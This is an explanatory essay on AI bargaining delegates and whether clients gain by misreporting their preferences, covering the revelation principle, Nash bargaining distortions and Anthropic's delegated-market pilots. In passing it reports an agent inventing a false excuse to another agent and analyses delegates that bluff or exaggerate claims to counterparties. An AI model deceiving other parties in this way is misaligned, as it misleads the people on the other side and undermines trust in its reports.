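# Incentives to misreport preferences to one's own AI bargaining delegate

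## What an AI bargaining delegate is, and what people tell it

An AI bargaining delegate is an AI system that bargains for one person, using what that person has told it or shown it. It might negotiate the price of a second-hand bicycle or, in the most ambitious proposals, the objectives that a very powerful AI system will pursue, with a delegate for everyone affected. Either way, the delegate depends on its client's own account of what they want, which the client can falsify. Similarly, a house seller can tell her estate agent the lowest price she would really accept, or a higher one in the hope that the agent will fight harder. Whether lying benefits the client is a question for mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules for collective decisions among people who have private information and may not disclose it honestly.

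### From wishes to an outcome

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) introduces the problem of one machine with two owners through the example of a couple who buy a household robot together. Suppose the couple are Anna and Ben, and the robot has ten free hours a week. Anna wants it to cook and Ben wants it to garden, so every hour for one is an hour lost to the other. Anna's *true utility* assigns each possible division of the hours a number that measures how much she actually wants it, including when the outcome is uncertain. If she is indifferent between getting six hours for certain and a coin toss between two hours and ten, then her utility for six hours is halfway between her utilities for two and ten.

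Anna tells her delegate what she wants. This is her *report*, and it may be true or false. The delegate turns the report into a claim or a move, such as a bid, an offer or a refusal, and Ben's delegate does the same for him. A *bargaining rule* then turns the moves into an outcome, which is a number of hours for each person. The rule may be a formula, an auction, or haggling until both sides accept. Anna values the outcome according to her true utility, whatever she reported.

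Someone who knew how both delegates behave and how the rule works could skip the middle of this chain and write down the outcome for each pair of reports. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, models each delegate as a map π from reports to messages and the bargaining rule as a map g from messages to outcomes. People then face the composite g∘π, which maps reports to outcomes. In economic terms the composite is itself a *mechanism*, so results about mechanisms apply to the delegates and the rule together. This assumes that whoever runs the procedure sticks to the published rule and that each delegate responds to a given report in a fixed way. Dube does not assume that the delegate is on its client's side.

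Now let u be Anna's true utility, s whatever Ben reports, and f(r, s) the outcome when Anna reports r. A false report r is a *profitable misreport* if

u(f(r, s)) > u(f(u, s)).

Both sides of the inequality use Anna's true utility, so a lie that secures an outcome she only pretended to want is not a gain. If she does not know what Ben will report, she compares expected utilities instead. Dube's "manipulation gain" is the largest expected improvement over honest reporting that any available report could bring her. When it is zero, she cannot do better than to report honestly.

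Bargaining can also fail, and the *disagreement point* is what each person gets if it does. For Anna and Ben, let it be that the robot goes back to the shop and both have zero hours. The best-known formula for a bargain starts from there. The mathematician John Nash proposed it in 1950, and the *Nash bargaining solution* is the outcome x that maximises the product of everyone's utility gains over the disagreement point D. With v for Ben's utility, it maximises

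(u(x) − u(D)) × (v(x) − v(D))

over the outcomes that leave neither of them worse off than D. With more people there are more factors, one for each. If every hour is worth one unit to whoever gets it, and Anna receives x hours, the product is x(10 − x), which is largest at five hours each. If Anna could borrow her sister's robot for two hours a week should the purchase fall through, the product becomes (x − 2)(10 − x) and she receives six. A better fallback earns a larger share.

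Anna gains nothing by declaring that she cares ten times as much about everything, because multiplying all her utilities by ten multiplies the whole product by ten and leaves the best x where it was. She can gain by misreporting her fallback. Suppose having no deal is worth two hours to her, but she claims it is worth four. If the formula uses her claim, the product (x − 4)(10 − x) is largest at seven hours, which is one hour more than she would get by telling the truth.

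Economists use two standards for whether a mechanism removes the incentive to misreport. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if an honest report is best for each person whatever the others report. An example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, and each delegate bids the value its client reported. A client's report then affects whether she wins but not the price she pays if she does. The weaker standard is *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, under which an honest report is best on average if the others are honest too. An example is an auction in which the winner pays her own bid, two bidders have values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, and each delegate bids half of what its client reports. Against an honest rival, an honest report gives the best average result. But if Anna values the object at 80 and learns that her rival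 has reported 20, she does better to report 21 and pay 10.50 than to report 80 and pay 40. Unlike strategy-proofness, the weaker standard therefore depends on what people believe about one another.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of setting an AI's objectives from everyone's wishes goes back to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay from what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay proposed that a superintelligent AI should carry out what humankind would wish if people knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". In its opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and the box with the diamond his volition. Fred's report is sincere but mistaken, so a delegate that knew where the diamond was would not serve him by following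 it literally.

When people's wishes conflict, Yudkowsky wants the AI to act on those that cohere. Coherence should reflect the "balance, concentration, and strength" of individual volitions, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Coherence grows as more people agree and as they hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy, and blocking it should be easier than building it. This account gives the direction of each factor's effect, but not how much strength on one side offsets a given number of people on the other.

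Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains some of the proposal's intent. It says the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips if nearly everyone would object to that, but stay out of disagreements over pizza toppings. If two people want juice and the helper can bring only one kind, it should look for a kind they both like. Failing that, it should find a kind that one likes and the other does not mind, and decide who wins by flipping a coin or something similar. This is a sensible way to treat two friends, but hardly an adequate rule for bargaining among everyone on Earth.

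Lying is not much of a worry in the 2004 essay, because Yudkowsky allows that the AI might have a complete readout of a person's brain state, and such an AI would not have to rely on what the person says. Without a readout, the AI has to learn from people themselves how strongly they feel. If strong feelings then count for more, people have a reason to overstate them.

Critch makes the bargaining explicit by considering two parties, perhaps nations, who may build one AI system together. He asks which policies for the system are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would serve one party better without serving the other worse. These are the policies that maximise a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, each computed with that party's own beliefs, and the parties would bargain over the weights. The disagreement point, where each builds its own system, is unattractive because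 for nations it could mean an arms race under time pressure. Critch assumes, however, that the players have common knowledge of their situation, including each other's beliefs, so they have little to lie about. He leaves it to future work to bring that knowledge about or do without it.

Contributors to online forums on AI alignment later combined these ideas. They proposed a bargain among everyone alive when the AI is launched, with each person represented by an AI negotiator, called an "AI lawyer" in one version. They have differed over the disagreement point. One suggestion is that everyone dies, on the theory that if people can't agree on an AI, they will end up with a hostile one. A 2010 proposal instead uses a random choice of ruler.

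### What clients have told their delegates so far

Delegated bargaining already happens on a much smaller scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market among 69 employees of the company, which makes the Claude models. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Each had a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language without consulting the employees again. In the market whose results counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. Anthropic calls the project a pilot, and the participants were volunteers trading with colleagues for small sums. Still, it shows that agents can turn people's reported preferences into deals without human intervention.

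In Anthropic's study, sellers who asked for aggressive tactics received roughly $6 more for each item sold. Almost all of that gap came from the asking prices they had given in the interview, which were about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic accounted for these prices, the aggressive instruction had no statistically significant effect. The asking price therefore seems to have mattered more than the negotiating style a seller requested. But sellers chose their own asking prices, and those who asked for more may have owned better things, so the comparison cannot show that inflating a price earns a seller more.

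A short interview also leaves a lot out. One participant's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and their agents traded the books after a five-minute chat about reading tastes. The participants also ranked ten books themselves, and their agents' rankings matched theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for so short a conversation, but found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about their clients.

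Anthropic does not describe deceit in any of these gaps. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) distinguish eliciting a client's preferences from honouring them, and they trace failures of elicitation to two sources. Clients cannot put everything into words (nobody could rank the whole Netflix catalogue), and agents misread what clients do say. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to misread clients less as models improve, but the clients' own limits may persist. Deliberate falsehood is a further problem, and outsiders can find it hard to distinguish from a clumsy but honest description.

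A client can also show a delegate what she wants through her choices instead of stating it. In the experiment reported in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), about three-quarters of the subjects communicated their preferences to an AI agent at least as effectively through choices as through statements. The subjects were poor at judging which worked better for them. Those who delegated to the agent that relied on their statements wrongly believed, on average, that it would do better than the one that relied on their choices.

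According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays the Financial Times, one approach Anthropic is considering is to give agents digitally signed documents that verify a user's instructions and objectives. A signature can prove who issued the objectives and that nobody has altered them since, but not that they are what the user wants.

### Lying to a delegate and lying by a delegate

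A false report is a lie that the client tells her own delegate. This is distinct from the delegate misleading the other side, and either can happen without the other. In Project Deal, one employee's agent explained a delay to another agent by saying that life had got busy with a move to a new home. Anthropic counts this among the details that the agent made up, and suspects that Claude was playing the part of a human chatting online. But if Anna falsely tells her delegate that she would be content without a robot, and the delegate repeats this to Ben's delegate in good faith, Anna's lie misleads Ben.

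Instructions about tactics are separate from reports of preferences. An employee who told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first" was telling it how to bargain, and may have been completely honest about what the goods were worth to him. The rest of the argument is about lying to one's own delegate, and it discusses bluffing by delegates only where that affects whether the lie benefits the person who tells it.

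### Three designs

The effect of a false report depends on how the system turns reports into an outcome. With *open computation*, a published formula calculates the outcome from the reports, and the delegate does little more than pass on what Anna tells it. Examples include the Nash formula applied to reported utilities and an auction in which delegates bid whatever their clients reported. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, consider auctions among AI agents as a way to allocate resources fairly and settle conflicting preferences. With open computation, Anna's false fallback enters the calculation unchanged and gets her the extra hour.

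A *confidential delegate* reveals Anna's report to the other side only through the moves it chooses. She can tell it truthfully that no deal is worth two hours to her, and it can still open by demanding nine. If it is also *loyal*, it picks the available move that is best for her according to her report. The delegate then does the posturing that she might have done by lying. The agents in Project Deal came fairly close to this arrangement, since each had its client's prices and chose how to haggle. Some haggled better than others. In parallel runs of the market, an agent on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 model sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and one on the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.

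The remaining design is a *limited delegate*, which is unable or not allowed to make the best move even when it has a perfect report. The limit may come from how it learns, as with software that adjusts its bids step by step from past results, or from a rule that someone has imposed. Dube's example is a rule that caps bids at 40% of the reported value in an auction where the best bid would be half the true value. Negotiating agents for the public may well come with rules. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, reports, again from the Financial Times, that Anthropic has been consulting law firms on how an agent can be loyal to its client without overriding the other party's interests. Any rule that binds the agent, even a reasonable one, will sometimes rule out the best move for its client.

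## Why a loyal and confidential delegate gives no reason to lie to it

A house seller who gives her estate agent an inflated minimum price is trying to make him bargain harder. If he already bargains exactly as hard as is best for her, the lie makes him bargain too hard, and she loses sales she would have wanted. Economists call the general form of this argument the *revelation principle*. Dube traces it to work by Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Roger Myerson in 1979, among others.

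### The revelation principle

An equilibrium of a mechanism is a set of strategies such that nobody can do better on average by changing only their own. The revelation principle holds that, for any equilibrium of any mechanism, a second mechanism produces the same outcomes by simply asking people what they want, and that honest answers are an equilibrium of this second mechanism. The proof constructs it by giving each person a delegate.

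Suppose that Anna and Ben, the couple with the household robot, at first bargain in person. Each knows their own true utility and can only guess at the other's. Anna's strategy σ assigns a move to every utility she might have. A move can be a single bid, or a complete plan for a long haggle with a response to every offer Ben might make. Let U(m | u) be Anna's expected utility from the move m when her true utility is u and Ben follows his own strategy. In equilibrium, σ(u) is at least as good for her as anything else she could do:

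U(σ(u) | u) ≥ U(m | u) for every move m.

Now each of them hands their strategy to a delegate. Anna's delegate asks what her utility is and plays the move that σ assigns to her answer. If Ben is honest with his delegate, it plays as he would have played, so Anna faces the same opposition as before. Her delegate plays σ(u) if she reports her true utility u, and σ(r) if she reports a false utility r. But she could have played σ(r) herself when bargaining in person, and by the inequality above it is no better for her than σ(u), so no false report can beat the honest one. The same reasoning applies to Ben, and when both are honest, their delegates make the moves that the couple would have made.

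The mechanism with delegates is therefore Bayesian incentive compatible. It is strategy-proof only if σ(u) was Anna's best move whatever Ben did, as an honest bid is in a second-price auction. The moves themselves need not be honest. If Anna would have bluffed in person, her delegate bluffs for her by the amount that suits her true preferences, so lying to the delegate would add a second bluff to one that was already the right size.

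Economists have mostly used the principle as a shortcut in proofs. To show that no mechanism can achieve some result in equilibrium, they need only rule out the mechanisms in which people report honestly. Dube points out that building such a mechanism takes things a designer rarely has: knowledge of the equilibrium and of people's beliefs and payoffs, a trusted party to run the procedure, and a way for people to communicate everything they want. Dube argues that AI delegates can now fill these gaps, since they learn from data how to play and need only a few honest sentences from the client. The claim that a few sentences are enough seems optimistic, given how little Anthropic's agents learned about their clients from short interviews.

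### Two delegates in the same auction

Dube's experiments use an auction that is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a bidder values an item at 200. Her only rival's bid is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 300, and the higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bid of b, up to 300, wins with probability b/300 and leaves her a profit of 200 − b, so on average it earns

(200 − b) × b/300.

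Her average profit is largest at b = 100. She then wins a third of the time and makes a profit of 100 when she does, for an average of 33.3.

A *literal* delegate bids the value its client reports. If she reports her true value of 200, it bids 200 and she earns nothing, because whenever she wins she pays what the item is worth to her. If she reports 100, she earns 33.3 on average. A *strategic* delegate works out the best bid for someone with the reported value, which is half that value. If she reports 200, it bids 100 and she earns the same 33.3. If she reports 100, it bids 50, wins one time in six, and earns her 25 on average.

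| Reported value (true value 200) | Literal delegate's bid | Average earnings | Strategic delegate's bid | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 33.3 | 50 | 25.0 |
| 150 | 150 | 25.0 | 75 | 31.3 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 |
| 300 | 300 | −100 | 150 | 25.0 |

With either delegate, the best bid is 100, which is half the client's true value. The literal delegate bids whatever value the client reports, so she has to lie and report 100. The strategic delegate halves the reported value itself, so if she told it the same lie, it would bid only 50.

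A delegate's method also has to fit the auction. If the winner paid the rival's bid instead of her own, the literal delegate would be the better one. It would earn its client 66.7 on average if she honestly reported a value of 200. A delegate that still halved her report would earn her only 50, and she would do best to claim the item was worth 400.

Current language models can act as the strategic delegate, at least in an auction this simple. In July 2026, Dube told 25 of them to maximise a client's expected surplus and had them bid at reported values from 50 to 650. Seventeen always bid half the reported value, but never more than 300, which is certain to win. Some of the smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, were less precise. A client of any of the seventeen could not gain by lying about their value. When Dube then capped the bids, clients had a reason to inflate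 their reports. The test used a textbook auction with one rival, so it does not show that the same models could find the best move in a negotiation over many issues.

### How much a lie can gain

The revelation principle covers delegates that play an equilibrium. Dube's paper, a single-author preprint, extends the argument to delegates of any quality. Call a move *reachable* if some report would lead the delegate to play it. The delegate's *within-range regret* is the difference, for the client, between the best reachable move and the move that an honest report produces. With π(r) for the move the delegate plays after report r,

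W(u) = [the largest U(m | u) over reachable moves m] − U(π(u) | u).

In the same notation, the manipulation gain is

G(u) = [the largest U(π(r) | u) over reports r] − U(π(u) | u).

Dube's theorem is that W and G are always equal. The reachable moves are exactly the moves that some report leads to, so the maximum over all reports equals the maximum over all reachable moves. Both formulas then subtract the result of honesty from that maximum.

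The theorem is close to a restatement of the problem because its proof is so short, and Dube presents it as a generalisation of earlier results about bidding software. It is still useful because it turns a question about the client's incentive to lie into one about how the delegate plays. In the auction above, every bid is reachable with the literal delegate. The best bid earns 33.3 and an honest report earns nothing, so the literal delegate's within-range regret is 33.3. The strategic delegate already plays the best reachable bid when its client is honest, so its within-range regret is zero.

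A client whose delegate has zero within-range regret has no reason to lie to it, but she may still have good reason to replace it. A delegate that bids 10 whatever its client reports has only one reachable move, so lying to it is pointless. But it earns her just 6.3 on average, which is 27 less than the best bid would. Dube therefore distinguishes within-range regret from ordinary regret, which compares the delegate's move with every move the rule allows, not just the reachable ones. In 60,000 randomly generated games, within-range regret was smaller than ordinary regret in 58% of cases.

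For a loyal delegate, the regret is zero. Let C be the set of moves open to the delegate. If the client reports honestly, the delegate picks the move in C that is best for her true utility. If she lies, it still picks a move from C, so she cannot do better than she would by being honest.

This proof does not depend on how the bargaining rule works, so it applies whether a formula, an auction or haggling settles the bargain. The other delegates don't have to play well, provided that the loyal delegate picks the best move against what they actually do. Dube has worked through the theorem only for auctions, and names bargaining as one of the settings that would test how general it is.

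Loyalty in this sense requires skill as well as good intentions, because an incompetent delegate can give its client as much reason to lie as one that secretly works for somebody else. In another of Dube's tests, five models with the same instruction to serve the client chose from a menu of bids equal to a quarter, a half, three-quarters or all of the reported value. Four of them chose half, which was the best option. GPT-4o chose three-quarters, so a client who valued the item at 200 would have done better to report about 133, which would have lowered the bid from 150 to 100.

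The case for honesty is simplest when there is nobody to bargain with. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study *assistance games*, in which a robot's only aim is to satisfy one human whose utility function it does not know. The human sends the robot messages about their preferences, and the robot uses these to learn the utility function and choose an action. In the variants that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, the human has no incentive to lie, because a lie would only misdirect a robot that is already trying to satisfy them. A bargaining delegate also deals with other parties, so the result carries over only under further conditions.

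### What the argument takes for granted

The proofs hold the other side's behavior fixed, so when Anna changes her report, only her own delegate's move changes. This is why the delegate has to be confidential. If Ben's delegate could read Anna's report, a false one might improve its offers to her, and she would have to weigh that gain against the worse moves her own delegate would make. The same problem arises if Ben's delegate gradually adapts to how hers plays.

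An organiser who departs from the published rule can also make honesty costly. Suppose an auctioneer sees that a bidder has reported a value of 200 and then sets a minimum price of 190. Her strategic delegate would have bid 100, so her honesty has cost her nearly all of her expected profit. Dube also mentions collusion among delegates as a limit on the result.

Another condition is that the delegate uses everything its client knows about the other side. Suppose the bidder who values the item at 200 has learned that her rival will bid less than 60, while her delegate still expects anything up to 300. If she reports honestly, it bids 100 and she makes a profit of 100. If she reports 120, it bids 60, still wins, and she makes 140. She misreports her value to make up for what the delegate doesn't know about her rival. The remedy is to let clients report their information about the other side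 along with their preferences.

Dube's model also assumes that how much a person values an outcome depends only on their own private information. That fits Anna's liking for home cooking better than it fits bidding on a painting that may be a forgery, where a bidder would want to know what her rivals have found out about it. The truth must also be among the reports the delegate can accept, and telling it must not itself make the client worse off. Someone embarrassed by what she wants may have a reason to hide it even from a perfectly loyal delegate.

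The argument still roughly holds if the delegate makes small errors. Dube shows that if nobody could gain more than some amount ε by changing their delegate's move, nobody can gain more than ε by lying to it, because a lie affects the outcome only by changing that move. So if a delegate's play is always within a dollar of the best, its client can gain at most a dollar by lying. This matters in practice because real delegates will often have to approximate an equilibrium, since computer scientists know of no efficient way to calculate an exact one for games in general.

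Loyalty is harder to establish. Dube notes that everyone who deploys such a delegate assumes it acts for its client, but nobody certifies this. Dube considers certification the most consequential open problem in the framework. A platform that runs both the market and the delegates may have interests of its own, and rules that bind a delegate can also stop it from making its client's best move. A client who suspects either problem may reasonably wonder whether to misreport her preferences, but she would have to know in which direction the delegate errs, and by how much, to benefit from doing so.

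### The AI lawyer and whom it deceives

The forum proposal to give everyone an "AI lawyer" relies on the same reasoning. Its proposer saw that people would have an incentive to misstate their utilities if an AI system put their reports straight into a bargaining formula. An AI lawyer would instead submit whatever input was best for its client, so people would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers. The cunning would also have no advantage over the straightforward, provided the lawyers were equally able, which the AI agents of Anthropic's bicycle sellers, for example, were not. The proposer acknowledged that the result would fall short of the ideal bargain because the lawyers' inputs would be strategic.

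Another contributor objected that the lawyers would inherit their clients' incentive to lie to everyone else. Suppose everyone dies if the lawyers fail to agree, and the formula can select only outcomes that everybody prefers to death. A lawyer can then claim that its client would rather die than live with some outcome she would actually accept. This rules out that outcome, and the formula may select one she likes better. But if enough lawyers do this, no outcome is left. Each lawyer will exaggerate until the added risk to its client outweighs the better terms, so the objector concluded that some chance of catastrophe must remain. The objector compared this to the tragedy of the commons, because each lawyer considers the danger to its own client and ignores the danger to everyone else.

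Anna and Ben's robot shows the size of the effect when less is at stake. As before, the Nash formula divides ten hours a week using the fallbacks that the two sides claim, and the robot goes back to the shop if those claims add up to more than ten. Anna's true fallback is zero. Her lawyer does not know what Ben's lawyer will claim, and treats every figure from zero to ten as equally likely. If Anna's lawyer claims a hours and Ben's claims c, the formula gives Anna (10 + a − c)/2 hours when they agree. Averaged over all the values of c, and counting failure as zero hours, she gets

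(10 − a)(10 + 3a)/40.

An honest claim of zero would always lead to a deal and bring her 2.5 hours on average. The best claim is 3⅓ hours, which raises her average to 3⅓ even though the deal then fails a third of the time. A loyal lawyer would therefore make that claim. All these failures are wasteful, since the robot offers ten hours and Ben's claimed fallback is almost never that high.

Anna still does best by telling her lawyer the truth and letting it lie for her. If she falsely told it that her fallback was worth two hours, it would claim 4⅔. The deal would then fail 47% of the time, and her average would drop to 3.2 hours.

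The objector also expected lawyers to take more risks if failure were less terrible than death. The example partly supports this. If Anna really could borrow her sister's robot for two hours, her lawyer would again claim 4⅔ hours and the deal would again fail 47% of the time, compared with a third when she had no fallback. Some of that increase is legitimate, because she now needs a deal less. Even if her lawyer honestly claimed two hours, the deal would fail a fifth of the time.

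The lawyers risk failing to agree because each is unsure what the other will claim. If Anna's lawyer knew that Ben's would claim five hours, it would claim five as well, and the two claims would fit exactly. The objector's conclusion that some risk must remain is therefore too strong for lawyers who can predict each other perfectly, but it is much more plausible for lawyers who keep their clients' secrets. Confidentiality makes it safe for Anna to be honest with her lawyer, but it also leaves Ben's lawyer unsure how much it can claim.

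Removing secrecy on only one side would not help either. *Lying in negotiations*, an online essay, argues that every bargaining solution is "maximally vulnerable to lying" when one party knows the other's true utility and can misstate his own. The essay calls an outcome admissible if the rule would select it for some possible bargaining partner. The informed party can then choose the admissible outcome he likes best and report the preferences that would make the rule select it. Under the Nash solution, the admissible outcomes are those that improve on the disagreement point for both parties. If Ben's lawyer knew that Anna would accept anything above zero, and that her lawyer would say so, it could claim a fallback of 9.9 hours and win him 9.95 of the ten. A different formula would change which outcomes are admissible, but the lawyer could still choose among them.

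The proposer accepted that AI lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and suggested alternatives, including AI lie detectors and learning people's values from data that predates any incentive to distort it. A cleverer mechanism was another possibility, but the proposer noted that most known designs rely on monetary payments, which seem out of place when people are bargaining over what a powerful AI system should do. Even with payments, some loss is often unavoidable when people have private information and can refuse a deal.

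## How false reports change a Nash bargain

Anna's lawyer won her extra hours by misstating one number, the value to her of having no deal. A full report of her preferences could also misstate how she feels about risk and how much of one thing she would give up for another. Economists study these lies with a *distortion game*. Each side submits a utility function, a formula such as Nash's determines the outcome from the two submissions, and each side judges that outcome by its true utility. The analysis is the same whether a client lies to a delegate that passes on her report or tells the truth to one that distorts it on her behalf. In the examples below, everyone knows that having no deal is worth zero to both sides, so nobody can lie about that.

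### Claiming to be less cautious

Suppose Anna and Ben are again dividing the robot's ten hours, but Anna now values each extra hour less than the one before. Her true utility for x hours is √x, while Ben still gets one unit of utility from every hour. If both report honestly, the Nash formula maximises √x × (10 − x), and Anna receives 3⅓ hours. If she claims her utility is x, she receives five.

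Anna's true utility makes her *risk averse*. She would rather have five hours for certain than toss a coin for all ten. Ben is *risk neutral* and doesn't mind which he gets. Anna gets fewer hours because of her caution. At an equal split, Ben would accept a risk of up to 9.1% of losing the robot in exchange for an extra half hour, but Anna would accept only 4.7%. The Nash solution is the division at which the two are equally willing to run such a risk for a tiny gain. Here it gives Anna 3⅓ hours and Ben 6⅔, and at that division each would accept a risk of about 7% for another half hour.

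In 1981, Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved the general result that a person gets more from a Nash bargain if the opponent is more risk averse. They proved the same for the best-known alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives each person the same fraction of the most they could have gained. Under that rule, Anna would get 3.8 hours if she reported honestly, so she would still have a reason to lie.

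Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, works through a small distortion game in which the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff. Each side can claim to be risk neutral or to have a square-root utility. Applied to the robot, the same calculation gives Anna these hours:

| | Ben claims to be risk neutral | Ben claims a square root |
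|---|---|---|
| Anna claims to be risk neutral | 5 | 6⅔ |
| Anna claims a square root | 3⅓ | 5 |

Whatever Ben claims, Anna gets more by claiming to be risk neutral, and the same is true of Ben. A claim that is best whatever the other side does is called a *dominant strategy*. The result does not depend on there being only two possible claims. If Anna reports a utility function u and Ben reports v, the Nash formula selects the x at which

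u′(x)/u(x) = v′(10 − x)/v(10 − x).

As x grows, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they meet only once. A report that makes the left side larger therefore moves the meeting point towards more hours for Anna. For any risk-averse or risk-neutral utility that starts at zero, the left side is at most 1/x, and with a report of risk neutrality it equals 1/x at every x.

In *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, Crawford and Varian (1979) established this result for a single divisible good. Yakar Kannai had shown in 1977 that a similar result holds for several goods, provided everyone knows how each person ranks the possible bundles. Each person then does best to report the least risk-averse utility function that fits the known ranking. Anna can choose her best report without knowing how cautious Ben is or guessing what he will claim, as long as she knows that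 neither of them may claim to enjoy risk.

If both follow this advice, they get five hours each, whatever their true attitudes to risk. The robot still works all ten hours, so lying wastes none of them. But Ben, who had no caution to hide, gets 1⅔ hours fewer than if both had been honest. Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, points out that this favours the more cautious person, because people closer to risk neutrality have less room to lie.

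*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that bolder bargainers do not always get better terms. Caution weakens a bargainer when it concerns breakdown or outcomes nearly as bad. One person can be more cautious than another about every gamble that avoids such outcomes and still get better terms against any opponent. So Anna mainly needs to appear unafraid of losing the robot, and she could admit to being timid about a gamble between six hours and eight.

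Sometimes a person can gain by seeming more cautious than he is. *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982) studies agreements that are gambles and may leave someone worse off than having no deal. Suppose both sides are otherwise risk neutral, and the robot has an even chance of being faulty. If it is faulty, it does no work and Anna loses an hour a week to repairs. If losing an hour is as bad for her as gaining one is good, the Nash formula gives her 5½ hours if the robot works. If losing an hour is twice as bad, it gives her six, because the deal has to compensate her for the risk. Anna would therefore gain by exaggerating her fear of losses. Martin Osborne found another exception in a model where each side waits for the other to give in. In that model, a person may want to act as if he were more risk averse than he is.

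An agreement about what a powerful AI system should do could easily leave some people worse off than no agreement would, so it is hard to predict whether they would gain by understating or overstating their caution.

### Misstating what one wants

A person's ranking of bundles is often private too. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing a plot of land and the water from a well, and each gets nothing if they fail to agree. Anna's true utility is 0.6 times her share of the land plus 0.4 times her share of the water. Ben's weights are 0.9 for land and 0.1 for water. Both are risk neutral, so neither can gain by claiming to be more willing to take risks.

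If both are honest, the Nash formula gives Anna all the water, because she values it more relative to land than Ben does, and a sixth of the land. Her utility is 0.50 and Ben's is 0.75. If she instead claims weights of 0.89 for land and 0.11 for water, she still gets all the water, but her share of the land rises to 44%. The table shows the effect of this and other claims when Ben is honest, with both utilities calculated from true weights.

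| Weight Anna claims for land | What she gets | Anna's true utility | Ben's true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (honest) | all the water, 17% of the land | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | all the water, 33% of the land | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.89 | all the water, 44% of the land | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 0.95 | no water, 56% of the land | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Anna's lie is easier to understand as a way to lower a market price. Suppose she and Ben have 100 tokens each, and the prices of land and water adjust until the two of them want to buy exactly what there is. With linear utilities like theirs, this market produces the same division as the Nash formula. *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding* (2024) states this equivalence for any number of buyers and goods. With honest reports, all the land costs 120 tokens and all the water costs 80, so Anna has 20 tokens left for land after buying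 the water. When she feigns indifference to water, its price falls to 22. She still buys all of it and has 78 tokens left for land.

In an example from *Nash equilibria in Fisher market* (2010), a buyer who values two goods at 10 and 3 gains by reporting values of 5 and 15, which reverses her true order of preference.

Anna's best claim depends on Ben's, so she no longer has a dominant strategy. She does best by claiming a weight as close as possible to his 0.9 without going over it. If she claims 0.95, the formula treats Ben as caring relatively more about water and gives it all to him. Both are then worse off than if she had been honest.

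Someone who lies without knowing the other side's report therefore has to be careful. Suppose Anna knows only that Ben's weight on land is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 1, and that he will report it honestly. Her best claim is then about 0.72, which gives her 0.545 on average, compared with 0.50 if she is honest. The mechanism therefore isn't even Bayesian incentive compatible. But about 29% of the time, Ben's weight is lower than her claim. He then gets the water although Anna cares relatively more about it, and both could gain by trading afterwards. If Anna had known Ben's report, she could have chosen a lie that took from him without wasting any of what they have to share.

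*The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (2016) reports that in such a market with linear utilities, a buyer can at most double their true utility by lying, however many buyers and goods there are. For buyers who always spend fixed fractions of their budget on each good, lying can multiply true utility by at most about 1.44.

These limits are consistent with the claim in *Lying in negotiations* that a liar who knows the other side's utility can take almost everything, because that claim allows the liar to misstate his fallback as well. If the fallback is public and nobody may claim to enjoy risk, the Nash formula guarantees each of two people at least half of the most they could have had, measured by the utility they report. Suppose an agreement gave Ben less than half. Replacing it, with some small probability, by the outcome in which he gets everything would lower Anna's utility by that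 percentage and raise Ben's by a larger one. The product of their utilities would increase, so the original agreement cannot have been the Nash solution. So no claim by Anna can push an honest Ben below 0.50. With n people, the same argument guarantees each person only 1/n, which offers an honest person little protection in a bargain among everyone alive.

### When both sides distort

*Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) studies two people who divide several goods and both choose their reports strategically. They can report any increasing utility function that shows no taste for risk, so they can misstate their rankings as well as their attitudes to risk. Sobel found that any division a market with equal budgets would produce from their true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of this reporting game.

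In one such equilibrium, Anna reports her true weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and Ben falsely reports the same ones. Ben's report guarantees him half of the total value at those weights, whatever Anna reports. Since these are her true weights, her utility cannot exceed 0.50. Her report limits Ben in the same way, so the best bundle he can get is five-sixths of the land, which is worth 0.75 to him. Neither can do better by changing only their own report. The division is the same as if both had reported honestly, but Ben's lie prevents Anna from gaining by lying.

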